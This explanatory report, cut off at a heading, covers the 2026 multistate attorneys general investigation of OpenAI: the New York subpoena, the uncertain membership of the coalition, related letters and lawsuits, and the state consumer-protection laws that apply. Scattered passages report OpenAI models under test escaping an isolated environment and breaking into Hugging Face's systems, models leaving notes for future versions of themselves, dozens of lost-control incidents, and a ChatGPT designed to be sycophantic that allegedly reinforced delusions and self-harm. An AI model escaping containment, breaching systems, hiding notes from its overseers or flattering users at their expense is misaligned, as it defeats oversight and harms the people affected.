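# The Multistate Attorneys General Investigation of OpenAI: How It Was Organized and What It Can Compel

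## The June 2026 subpoena and the states behind it

On 12 June 2026 the attorney general of New York, Letitia James, served a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents or information, on OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. James sent it on behalf of a group of states that are jointly investigating how OpenAI's products affect their users. No attorney general announced the investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported it first that evening, other outlets followed, and OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had received the subpoena. Much of the coverage says the group includes 42 states, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker than the number of headlines suggests.

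Each American state has an attorney general, a chief legal officer who can investigate companies and sue them on behalf of the state and its residents. The usual tool against a company that sells to the public is a state consumer-protection law against unfair or deceptive business practices, often called a UDAP law (for "unfair or deceptive acts or practices"). Legislatures wrote these laws broadly, and most are decades older than chatbots. They apply to a chatbot much as they would to a used car or a diet pill, covering what the seller told customers and how it treated them. On 1 June, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, asking a court to make the company comply with such a law, according to *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) from EPIC, a privacy research group in Washington.

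An attorney general's staff use an investigative subpoena before any lawsuit to find out whether they have a case, and in most states they can issue one without first asking a judge. Alabama has published one that it sent to OpenAI in August over a separate matter, and it gives a fair idea of the form. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) cites the section of the Alabama Code that authorizes it, is addressed to OpenAI's general counsel, and sets out sixteen numbered requests. Some are for documents and others are for written answers, such as the names of employees who raised safety concerns. The subpoena also forbids the company to destroy anything relevant during the inquiry.

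Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* describes the June subpoena as a step to gather information, not a formal charge of wrongdoing. The states may review what OpenAI sends them and take no further action.

In a multistate investigation, several attorneys general share this work. One or a few lead states direct it, and the others contribute staff, evidence or just their names. The group has no legal powers of its own. Each office keeps the powers its own state's law gives it and decides for itself whether to settle, sue or drop out, so it matters which states are members.

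### What New York asked for and how OpenAI answered

New York's subpoena is not public, so its contents have come out only through the press. The Journal's reporters saw the document itself, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. Political Wire, a politics site, reproduced two sentences of their article, one of which lists the subjects:

- advertising
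- user engagement and retention
- what OpenAI does with customers' personal and health information
- its dealings with children and older people
- its deep learning models
- sycophancy in those models
- company policies

Reuters reported the same subjects, except for sycophancy, from an unnamed person familiar with the matter in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (Méndez and Seetharaman, 2026). The list is probably accurate, though it may not be complete, because a newspaper that viewed the document and a wire service with its own source agree so closely.

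"Engagement and retention" is the industry's term for how much people use a product and whether they keep coming back. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their welfare. The two may well be connected, since a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear may also hold their attention longer. Several states have since made roughly that allegation in court. "Deep learning models" are the trained neural networks that produce ChatGPT's answers, so the request covers the technology as well as marketing and customer data. On health data, Tom's Hardware points out that people tell a chatbot about medical worries, emotional distress and family trouble in ordinary conversation, which they would be less likely to do with a search engine.

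The press has published only a list of the subpoena's topics, not the wording of the requests, the years they cover, the deadline for answering or the statute that New York relied on. The topics are typical consumer-protection matters, but that is an inference from the list. Some outlets reported details that the list does not contain. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) reports that the subpoena seeks internal policies on safety testing before product releases. ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reports that investigators are asking whether ChatGPT's design encourages excessive use. Both are plausible readings of "company policies" and "engagement", but neither outlet identifies a source for the added detail.

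In response, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and meant to "engage constructively with their offices". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) adds that the company said it was cooperating. *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026) reports a longer statement to the Associated Press, in which OpenAI listed protections already in place: a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors and people in difficulty, software that estimates a user's age, parental controls, and a ban on advertising aimed at children. The Next Web noted that the company did not say when it had introduced the safeguards for minors and people in difficulty, or how they work.

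The statement commits OpenAI to very little, because a company can engage constructively with an investigation and still object to many of the requests. OpenAI had also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing only days before, which gave it a reason to sound calm.

### Which states are taking part

New York's role is the best-documented fact about the group. The Journal saw a subpoena from James's office, and the Reuters source also named New York's attorney general as the sender.

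ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says* relays a New York Times report that New York and Colorado are among the states leading the investigation. This account is second-hand, but its source is a named newspaper that was in contact with the company. The word "among" means that other states may also be leading it.

ConsumerAffairs, a consumer news site, gives a different pair, New York and California, without citing a source. California would be an unsurprising choice because OpenAI has its headquarters there and the state's attorney general has a large staff, but a writer could have assumed its involvement for the same reasons. California's membership remains only a possibility until someone with knowledge of the group confirms it.

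The press has named no members beyond these three states. OpenAI declined to identify the others when The Next Web covered the story. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general on Saturday 13 June to ask for details, and none had replied when Condon's story ran that afternoon. The lack of replies is weak evidence, given the short time and because government offices are mostly closed at weekends.

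### Where the number 42 comes from

The earliest reports do not give the number of states. Méndez (2026), in *OpenAI under investigation by coalition of state attorneys general, WSJ reports*, summarized the Journal's article for Reuters at 7:32 that Friday evening and referred to "a coalition". Reuters' fuller story an hour and a half later, which had its own source, did the same, as did Bloomberg. The Associated Press referred to "several states" on Saturday, and the ABA Journal, working from the Times, also used "several".

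By 13 June, news outlets were also reporting the figure 42. The Turkish news agency Anadolu, crediting the Journal, reported that a coalition of 42 state attorneys general had subpoenaed OpenAI. Other outlets carried Anadolu's text, including Malaysia's national news agency, Bernama, in *OpenAI Being Investigated By Coalition Of 42 Us State Attorneys General* (2026), and the Turkish broadcaster TRT, in TRT World's *OpenAI subpoenaed by 42 US states over business practices and user safety*. The Next Web gave the same figure that day and also credited the Journal, but dated the Journal's report to Thursday instead of Friday. Tom's Hardware put 42 in its headline but wrote only "a coalition" in the article. Two days later, Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026), published on the technology site eWeek, described a "42-state coalition".

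Those of these outlets that give a source for the number all cite the same Journal article, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Political Wire reproduced two sentences of that article, which describe "a coalition of state attorneys general" and give no figure. The Journal may have printed one further down or added it in a later edition, but the Reuters reporter who summarized the article that evening didn't mention it. That omission is possible but a little odd if the figure was there, because it would have been the most striking fact in the article.

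The number may also have come from a December 2025 letter in which a group of attorneys general demanded that OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies provide safeguards for vulnerable users of chatbots. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025) lists all 42 signatories. Anadolu's article, as printed by TRT World, attributes the letter to "the 42 state attorneys general", with the definite article, as if the same group had sent both the letter and the subpoena. It cites the Journal's report as its source for the letter too, so the Journal apparently mentioned the letter in its story about the subpoena. An editor in a hurry could easily have applied the letter's number to the subpoena.

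That explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence doesn't prove it. The Journal may have reported 42 for both groups. The match could also be a coincidence, because large multistate groups often end up at about this size. For example, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), an article from the technology newsletter Platformer, puts the number of attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta at 42.

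The letter was signed by 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories (American Samoa, Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands), so anyone who took the number from it and wrote "42 states" was also wrong about the letter. New York and Colorado signed. California, Texas and ten other states did not. If ConsumerAffairs is right that California is a leader of the June group, then that group is not the same set of offices as the letter's signatories, even if the two are the same size. If the two states named by the Times are the only leaders, we can't tell from the list whether the groups match, because both states signed the letter.

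The size of the group remains unconfirmed. The evidence supports a description such as "a group of states led by New York, with Colorado reported as another leader", but not "42 states", and no attorney general is known to have confirmed that figure since. The true number could still be 42 or higher. The number matters in practice because each additional state brings its own statute and penalties, and OpenAI would have to satisfy that state separately in any settlement.

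### The investigation in early December 2026

Nearly six months after the subpoena, no official statement about the June investigation had come to light, nor had any resulting lawsuit, settlement or court filing over the subpoena. This absence is weak evidence of what was happening, because an attorney general can issue a subpoena without opening a court case, and a dispute over one normally enters the court record only when one side asks a judge to step in. OpenAI may have been handing over documents all along, or the two sides may still have been arguing about which documents it had to provide.

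In the meantime, states took a growing number of other actions against OpenAI that were separate from the June inquiry. The first followed an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated computing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 3 August, fifteen attorneys general, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They asked the company to preserve its records of the incident and to stop tests of that kind until it could show that it ran them safely. The signatories could warn that a court might later punish the destruction of evidence, but their letter could not force OpenAI to stop a test or produce a file. They did not mention the June subpoena, and New York, Colorado and California were not among them.

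Alabama then followed its earlier inquiry with the subpoena containing the sixteen requests, which the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced on 24 August. The state is trying to find out whether the company broke Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The subpoena concerns the July incident and model testing, whereas the subjects reported for New York mostly concern ChatGPT's users.

The lawsuits of 14 October are much closer to the subjects of the June subpoena. Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts that day. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states filed independently as part of a coordinated bipartisan effort, although the Platformer article notes that all the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. Associated Press' *Eight U.S.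 states are suing OpenAI* (2026) reported that the claims rest on state consumer-protection laws. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged some people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI answered that its protections for young users go beyond those of many rivals, and that it wanted state policies to apply to the whole industry rather than one company.

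It is unknown whether any of the eight belonged to the June group. The overlap in subject matter hints at a connection, since an agreeable design and sycophancy are the same thing. But a state could have built such a case from private lawsuits and press reports without seeing any documents from New York's inquiry. A suit also wouldn't prove that a state had left the group, because members keep the right to sue on their own.

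California sued OpenAI separately on 16 November, in San Francisco Superior Court. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and calls its conduct a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. His case concerns the July incident and others like it, so it does not settle California's place in the June group.

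The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes how OpenAI has handled another state's demands, though it is one side's account, written to persuade a judge. In it, Bonta says that OpenAI answered his office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also says that the company refused to give details of every incident it knew about, but admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so, which is nearly word for word what the company promised the June group.

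The table compares the states' known actions. In the June column, "not named" means no report has placed the state in the group or ruled it out.

| State | Signed December 2025 letter | June 2026 group | Signed August 2026 letter | Own action against OpenAI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Yes | Served the subpoena | No | None known apart from the June subpoena |
| Colorado | Yes | Reported leader (New York Times, via ABA Journal) | No | None known |
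| California | No | Reported leader (ConsumerAffairs, no source given) | No | Subpoenas; lawsuit, 16 November |
| Florida | Yes | Not named | Yes | Lawsuit, 1 June |
| Alabama | Yes | Not named | Yes | Subpoena, announced 24 August |
| Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Montana | Yes | Not named | Yes | Lawsuits, 14 October |
| West Virginia | Yes | Not named | No | Lawsuit, 14 October |
| Kansas, Nebraska | No | Not named | Yes | Lawsuits, 14 October |
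| Arizona | No | Not named | No | Lawsuit, 14 October |

New York and Colorado, the two states most likely to be running the June investigation, did not sign the August letter or any of the autumn complaints. Neither has publicly stated a view of OpenAI's conduct since June.

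## How the states formed a group and divided the work

New York and Colorado have not explained how their group formed or how it divides the work. But other multistate investigations have followed a fairly standard pattern, and attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about chatbots three times in the year before the subpoena. From that pattern and those letters, we can make a reasonable guess about how the June group works.

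### How one office's case becomes a joint one

Most of these investigations start with staff lawyers who work under the elected attorneys general. According to Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide for companies under investigation, assistant attorneys general from different states exchange information on weekly calls and at conferences. A run of consumer complaints, a whistleblower or a prominent news story then gives them a reason to act together. In other cases, one state investigates a company alone, finds that the practice affects people nationwide, and invites other states to join.

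A small office may have little choice but to ask other states for help. Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy*, a set of teaching materials for law students, includes a hypothetical case by Peter Brann in which New Hampshire's two-person consumer division obtains documents suggesting that a huge retailer sold its customers' data. The division can't read everything the company has sent, can't afford to hire anyone who could, and rarely takes a case to trial. Students must decide whether to call other states and which ones.

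New York has one of the largest attorney general's offices in the country and could have investigated OpenAI by itself. Partners mainly give it more bargaining power. Cox, Widman and Totten (2018), in *Strategies of Public UDAP Enforcement*, studied 798 consumer-protection cases and compared what governments collected, excluding money for consumers. Where governments collected anything, large joint cases brought in an average of $102.5 million each, compared with $340,000 for a state acting alone. The medians were $30 million and $12,000.

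The size of the target probably explains most of the gap between those figures, so they don't show that joining forces multiplies a penalty by several hundred. The usual defendant in a single-state case was a home-repair contractor, who doesn't have $30 million to pay, while states form groups to pursue national companies that do. The comparison also included only seven large joint cases, and joint cases with only a few enforcers averaged $640,000. OpenAI is a very large target however many states take part.

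States often find partners through the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), whose members are the attorneys general of the 56 states and territories, including the District of Columbia. NAAG runs the conferences where their staff meet. It traces modern joint consumer cases to a settlement with General Motors in the late 1970s, and by its count, states were concluding 25 to 35 multistate settlements a year by about 2021. According to NAAG's guide to collaboration, the circumstances that favor a joint case include a problem that several offices already prioritize and a wish to spare a company inconsistent investigations. Sometimes the company itself asks to settle with everyone at once.

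NAAG handles administration and leaves policy to the attorneys general. Kelley Drye, a law firm that employs former state lawyers, calls it a misnomer to describe a joint letter or investigation as NAAG's own, as people often do. The firm's *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* describes a 2022 meeting where state officials said NAAG has no say in whom the states investigate or how they resolve a case, so OpenAI gains nothing by negotiating with NAAG.

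### What the lead states decide and what each state keeps

The office that starts a case often proposes the working group and offers to chair it. The law professor Elysa Dishman describes the group's structure as a pyramid in *Enforcement Piggybacking and Multistate Actions* (2020). A few lead states at the top, sometimes organized as an executive committee, coordinate document review, negotiate with the company, and generally file the first lawsuits if the states sue. Below them, some states lend staff, join regular strategy calls, and share costs and legal research. Others contribute nothing before signing the settlement that the leaders have prepared.

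New York is the most natural leader for such a group. Dishman cites 2015 research by the political scientist Paul Nolette, which found that New York had led multistate actions twice as often as the next most active state. California was also in Nolette's top ten. Colorado was not, but unlike New York, it sat on the fourteen-state executive committee for the $25 billion National Mortgage Settlement of 2012.

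States volunteer for the committee for different reasons. In Brann's invented case, Connecticut joins because its consumer chief regularly does this kind of work, while Arizona may want the legal fees that committee members collect. Ohio, where the retailer has its headquarters, also volunteers, and one of its senior officials then says on a strategy call that she hopes the investigation won't become a "witch-hunt" against a prominent local company. The other states have to decide whether they can still speak freely in front of Ohio's officials. California would raise a similar problem in a case against OpenAI, because it has an unusual interest in the company's conduct and an unusual stake in its success.

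The leaders can't commit anyone else to a deal. The officials at the 2022 meeting repeatedly described each state as a sovereign that can leave the group whenever it likes. According to NAAG's guide, if 40 attorneys general settle with a company, there are 40 settlement agreements, and many of them go to the signing state's own courts.

OpenAI's lawyers will probably deal mostly with a few people who can't sign for the other states. That may still suit the company. Dishman points out that a company often wants every state in the settlement, because any state left out can sue later. The leaders usually also send the proposed terms to states that took no part in the investigation, and only states that sign get a share of the money. The number of states in a final OpenAI settlement could therefore be quite different from the number that backed the subpoena.

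### The agreements that hold a group together

The states normally sign a common-interest agreement before they exchange anything sensitive. A lawyer who shows a confidential memo to an outsider may lose the right to keep it out of court, and another state's lawyers can count as outsiders. In the agreement, the states record that they share a legal interest and that they don't give up the material's protection by sharing it with each other. New York could then send Colorado its assessment of OpenAI's legal weaknesses, or an expert's draft opinion, with much less risk that OpenAI would later obtain it.

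The agreement can't make a document confidential if it never was, and a judge may decide that the states' interests were not close enough for the protection to apply. Public-records laws also weaken the protection because they differ widely from state to state. The states can promise to warn each other when a journalist or competitor asks for shared files and to claim every exemption available, but those promises don't override disclosure laws. A memo held by forty offices is therefore about as safe as it would be under whichever state's law protects it least.

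A common-interest agreement covers what the states write for each other. OpenAI would want a separate confidentiality agreement with the states for its own documents. Officials at the 2022 meeting said multistate investigations are slow partly because such agreements take a long time to negotiate. They also cited differences between state laws, disagreements among the states, and delaying tactics by some defense lawyers.

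The group must also decide who receives the documents. In merger cases, the states' standard solution is to have the company send its material to one "liaison state", which acts for the group. A model contract, *Letter Agreement Between a Group of Investigating States and a Producing Party*, sets out this arrangement. New York may be playing a similar role here, but no one has reported where OpenAI's documents go after they reach New York.

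In a tolling agreement, a company agrees that the state-law deadlines for suing will stop running for a set period. A state can then continue a long investigation without having to sue early just to protect its claims. Unlike the common-interest agreement, a tolling agreement needs OpenAI's signature, which the states can request but can't compel. The states have bargaining power because a state close to its deadline can sue instead, and most companies would prefer to keep talking.

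The deadlines could matter in this case because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A state with a strict three-year limit would have been losing claims about the company's earliest statements to users by the time New York served the subpoena. Some states have longer limits, or start counting only when they discover the problem. A tolling agreement normally preserves claims that have not expired when the company signs it, and only for the states it covers. A state that joined the group later would need to be added to the agreement.

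Finally, the states share labor. Dishman quotes a description of a multistate group as a "temporary law firm dedicated to a single case", with more resources than any one office could spare. In an investigation that covers deep learning models, technical expertise may be the most useful shared resource. Most consumer-protection offices would struggle to pay on their own for an expert who can examine how OpenAI trained a model to be agreeable, but one such expert could advise every state in the group.

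### Three letters before the subpoena

On 25 August 2025, NAAG sent a letter about children and chatbots to OpenAI, Meta, Google and other AI companies on behalf of 44 attorneys general from 42 states and two territories. Press reports had described chatbots holding sexually suggestive conversations with minors. Two Republicans, Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee and Alan Wilson of South Carolina, led the effort with two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina. This balance follows NAAG's rule that it takes up a policy action only if four attorneys general of different parties start it. The signatories promised to use every legal tool they had, but they proposed no specific enforcement action, as NAAG acknowledged when it announced the letter. The attorneys general of New York, Colorado and California all signed.

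California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI on their own in September. FeedBagel's *42 State Attorneys General Launch Coordinated Probe Into OpenAI*, an aggregator's page and so a weak source, describes a formal letter about child safety from Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware, who had also met with the company. The two states had leverage over OpenAI that the others lacked, because it is a Delaware company based in California and both offices were reviewing its restructuring plan.

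Four attorneys general led the more ambitious December letter: Republicans Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and JB McCuskey of West Virginia, and Democrats Matthew Platkin of New Jersey and Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts. They and 38 colleagues wrote to 13 companies, from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to small makers of companion chatbots such as Replika and Nomi AI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General summarized the main demands as robust safety testing, product recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers. Each company was to arrange a meeting with Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and to commit to changes by 16 January 2026.

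This time the attorneys general wrote about adults as well as children. They opened with "sycophantic and delusional outputs", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General*, and four of the six people whose deaths they listed were adults, the oldest of them 83. They asked the companies to keep decisions about model safety separate from decisions about revenue. They also warned, "Failing to adequately implement additional safeguards may violate our respective laws."

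Such letters have no legal force, but the states can later show a judge that they warned the company and offered it a chance to avoid a lawsuit. The lawsuit may come long after the warning. Gizmodo noted that 37 attorneys general wrote to health insurers about opioids in 2017. West Virginia, one of the states involved, sued an insurer over what seem to be related issues in the same week as the chatbot letter.

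The states announced the December letter before the deadline, so their announcements don't include OpenAI's answer. Whatever the company replied did not satisfy New York, which was demanding documents on much the same subjects five months after the deadline. Sycophancy and risks to children appear in both the letter's first lines and the Journal's list of what the subpoena covers. The subpoena also covers older people, which fits the deaths that the letter described. In the Connecticut Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), William Tong, the state's attorney general, had said he expected his colleagues to "remain active and engaged on this in the coming year".

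The August and December letters came from overlapping but different groups of offices, so they don't quite show a single coalition gradually losing patience. Thirty-four offices signed both letters. Ten signed only in August, including California, Tennessee and North Carolina, and eight signed only in December. Tennessee and North Carolina had helped lead the August letter, but the December letter had entirely different leaders. Neither New York nor Colorado led either letter.

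The leaders of the letters were connected through NAAG's consumer protection committee. Raoul and Skrmetti co-chaired it in late 2022, and Raoul and Sunday were its co-chairs by May 2025, according to *State Attorneys General Share Consumer Protection Viewpoints in Chicago* (2025). Raoul told the conference that states would have to work together more while federal consumer enforcement was uncertain. A standing committee like this makes it easy to collect forty signatures quickly, but an investigation needs people with time to read documents, which may be why the leaders changed in June.

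The table separates what reporters have established about the June group from what is only likely because other groups work that way.

| Part of the arrangement | June 2026 group | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Office that served the subpoena | New York | Confirmed: Journal reporters saw the document |
| Lead states | New York and Colorado, perhaps others | Reported by the New York Times, via ABA Journal |
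| Starting point | Possibly the December 2025 letter | Inferred from the shared subjects |
| Executive committee | Probably a small one that includes both leaders | Inferred from common practice |
| Common-interest agreement | Very likely | Inferred: sharing legal analysis without one would be risky |
| Tolling agreement | Unknown | Common in long investigations, but OpenAI would have to agree |
| Shared staff, experts and costs | Likely for the more active members | Inferred from common practice |
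| NAAG's role | Unknown, and at most administrative | Inferred from the association's role elsewhere |

### A different group for a different problem

A different set of states came together within weeks of the July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test. Brenna Bird of Iowa led the fifteen attorneys general behind the letter of 3 August, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published.

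Besides a halt to such tests, the signatories asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including any notes that its models had left for future versions of themselves. They also demanded that the company not punish employees who reported unlawful or harmful activity. The Iowa Attorney General's Office announced these requests in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Although Iowa described this as a demand for transparency, the signatories did not ask to see any of the records.

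Preserving records makes sense as a first step because it requires almost nothing of the states and protects the evidence while each office decides whether to go further. Alabama issued its subpoena the same month.

Eleven of the fifteen signatories had also signed the December letter, and Pennsylvania had helped lead it. The other four were Indiana, Kansas, Nebraska and Texas. Indiana and Nebraska had signed the August 2025 letter about children, but Kansas and Texas had signed neither of the chatbot letters and joined only when the subject was security. Nine states signed all three. Attorneys general evidently decide issue by issue which coalition to join, and joining Iowa would not have required anyone to leave New York's group.

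All fifteen attorneys general on the Iowa-led letter were Republicans, whereas the letters of August and December 2025 had leaders from both parties and a broad mix of signatories. Bird may have invited only Republicans, or Democrats may have declined. Two sets of states were pressing OpenAI at the same time, and the two reported leaders of the June investigation are Democrats.

### How groups come apart

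Partisan splits among attorneys general have worried people in the field for some time. At a 2022 conference, former Alabama attorney general Luther Strange described relations among the offices as less collegial than before, and former Maine attorney general Jim Tierney questioned how partisan some recent cases had become, according to Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022). By then, several states had left the National Association of Attorneys General. For several years, one party had held the association's presidency for two or three terms in a row, so the association responded by alternating it between the parties each year.

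Democratic states have hired Rohit Chopra, a former head of the federal consumer-finance regulator, to lead a team that recommends nationwide enforcement strategies, which seems likely to divide the states by party. But JD Supra's *Bipartisan Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance* argues that state enforcement in that field has become more bipartisan. The size of the June group would help to show whether the OpenAI case is bipartisan too. Fewer than half of the states have Democratic attorneys general, so a group of around 42 would have to include many Republicans, while a much smaller one might include none.

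States also disagree about how to divide settlement money. At a 2024 conference, the attorneys general of Illinois and the Northern Mariana Islands complained that executive committees sometimes divide settlements in ways that are unfair to the other members, according to Crowell's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* (2024). The leading states, however, do most of the work, and Dishman warns that fewer will want to lead if too many others sign on at the end for a share of the proceeds. Both concerns are reasonable, and a formula that satisfies one side tends to displease the other.

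A state that thinks it can do better alone may stay out. When most states settled with Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021, Alabama, New Hampshire, Oklahoma, Washington and West Virginia resolved or pursued their claims separately, according to NAAG's *About Multistate Enforcement Actions and Settlements*. Tierney told the 2022 conference that he had pulled Maine out of joint cases when he disagreed with them or thought they did too little for the most vulnerable people. States also settled with the e-cigarette maker Juul in separate groups and on separate terms.

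Rival leaders are a particular risk with OpenAI, because New York, California and Iowa each have a good claim to the role. Having three possible leaders also gives OpenAI more room to try to steer the case toward a state with a more pragmatic approach. The Reuters guide advises companies that this may sometimes help, but warns that an obvious attempt can backfire.

Florida sued in June and eight other states sued in October, rather than waiting for a joint case. A state that sues early can choose its own court and claims, and can take credit without needing forty other attorneys general to agree. But an early suit can also hurt the other states, because if a judge rejects a weak first case, OpenAI can use the ruling as an argument elsewhere, even though courts in other states don't have to follow it.

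Skrmetti defended joint action on similar grounds at another 2022 event, citing the $26 billion settlement with opioid distributors that he had worked on. He argued that without a coalition, the states would have gone to trial one after another and bankrupted the companies that distribute most of the country's medicines. He was defending his own deal, but the danger is real when the first claimants to win can take all of a company's money before others reach court.

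Kelley Drye notes that some states sue without leaving the group. If other states do leave, the subpoena stays in effect, because New York issued it under its own authority and could keep enforcing it alone.

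## Which consumer-protection laws apply to ChatGPT

To win a case, each state in the group would have to prove that OpenAI broke that state's own law. Most state consumer-protection statutes follow the federal ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Congress kept the wording general because a list of forbidden practices would soon have become outdated. The FTC and the courts have since developed fairly precise tests for "unfair" and "deceptive". State courts often borrow these tests, although some states have their own.

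### What a state must show for deception

In a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception. A company's statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers. Those consumers must be acting reasonably in the circumstances. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect people's choice or use of the product.

An attorney general who applies this test doesn't have to find anyone who believed the claim and lost money. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, and it treats proof that a claim is material as proof that injury is likely. It presumes that a company's express claims are material, and it usually presumes the same of claims about health and safety. The company's intent is also irrelevant in most states, though not in Colorado. Private plaintiffs, however, generally must show that the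 practice harmed them.

The reasonableness requirement protects companies from far-fetched complaints. The FTC's example is a buyer who thinks all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. The agency also tends to ignore puffery, meaning boasts that nobody takes seriously, but it rejected that defense from a company that sold a television antenna as an "electronic miracle". If a company aims a product at children or elderly people, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

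Deception by omission is harder for a state to prove, because a company has no general duty to tell customers everything they might like to know. Its silence is deceptive only if the missing fact would have corrected a misleading claim or a reasonable but mistaken expectation. But a company can't count on fine print to fix a misleading headline, and it may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying.

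### What a state must show for unfairness

A practice can be unfair even if the company has not lied. Under the federal statute, as quoted in *Misinterpreting Section 5(n) of the FTC Act* (2024), an unfair practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC had explained these conditions in a 1980 letter to two senators. Substantial injury usually means lost money, but a risk to health or safety can also count, as can a small harm to a large number of people. Emotional distress is ordinarily not enough, which is an obstacle in a case about a chatbot, where much of the alleged harm is psychological. The FTC said exceptions might be possible in extreme cases with clear, tangible injury. A suicide or a hospital admission is a physical harm, so it would not need that exception.

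When judging whether consumers could have avoided an injury, the FTC expects them to shop around and reject bad products. It steps in when a seller interferes with that choice, for example by withholding critical information or using undue influence on "highly susceptible" people. Its example of undue influence was selling fake cures to cancer patients. The agency also weighs the burdens of any remedy, including weaker incentives to innovate, and OpenAI would surely raise that point.

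*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a blog post by a lawyer writing as The Innovation Attorney, argues that states need not prove actual harm to any specific consumer under these laws. That is broadly right for deception claims. For unfairness claims, a state can rely on likely harm without naming a victim, but it still needs evidence that the harm would be substantial.

### New York's three statutes

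New York's attorney general can choose among three laws, and the choice affects which years of OpenAI's conduct the state can challenge.

Section 349 of the General Business Law is the main consumer statute. It covered only deception until 17 February 2026, when the FAIR Business Practices Act took effect and added unfair and abusive practices (see the law firm Skadden's *Businesses Beware*, 2026). The Act's definition of unfairness closely follows the federal one.

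The definition of "abusive" could suit a chatbot better. According to the text in the New York State Senate's *Deceptive acts and practices unlawful* (2025), a business acts abusively if it takes unreasonable advantage of any of these:

- a person's lack of understanding of a product's material risks
- a person's inability to protect their own interests when choosing or using it
- a person's reasonable reliance on the business to act in their interests

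Someone who asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking a medicine may well rely on it in that last way. OpenAI could argue that relying on a chatbot for this is unreasonable. Congress used similar language for financial companies in 2010, so New York would have some federal precedent, but none of it concerns software that people consult about personal problems.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March that narrowed the new law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them the same effective date as the original act. The law firm Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment to the New York FAIR Business Practices Act* explains the main changes. Only the attorney general can enforce the bans on unfair and abusive practices, while individuals can still sue over deception. The legislature also removed a clause that would have let the attorney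 general act against conduct that was not "consumer-oriented". OpenAI's conduct toward the millions of people who use ChatGPT at home easily meets that condition, but a dispute over a contract with one large corporate customer might not.

Before suing under section 349, the attorney general must normally give a company ten days to explain in writing why the state should not go ahead. The company has a complete defense if federal rules govern the practice and it complies with them. That defense would help OpenAI little unless a federal rule covered the conduct in question.

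New York's second law is section 63(12) of the Executive Law, which the state used in its civil fraud case against Donald Trump. It lets the attorney general go to court over "repeated" or "persistent" fraud or illegality in business. The New York State Senate's *General duties* (2025) gives the law's text, which defines fraud to include concealment and false promises. Conduct counts as repeated if it affects more than one person, so a single change to ChatGPT could qualify. Because the law also covers illegality, the state can base a case on a breach of another law.

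People have complained about this breadth for decades. Law360's *Trump's NY Civil Fraud Trial Spotlights Long-Criticized Law* (2024) reports that when legislators added the definition of fraud in 1965, the state's Department of Commerce objected that it did not require an intentional act.

Sections 350 and 350-a deal with false advertising. The New York State Senate's *False advertising* (2026) defines this as advertising that is "misleading in a material respect", whether through what it claims or what it omits. The definition refers to advertising for a "commodity", so OpenAI might argue that a chatbot subscription is a service and falls outside it. That argument would make little difference, because section 349 explicitly covers services.

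### California's and Colorado's statutes

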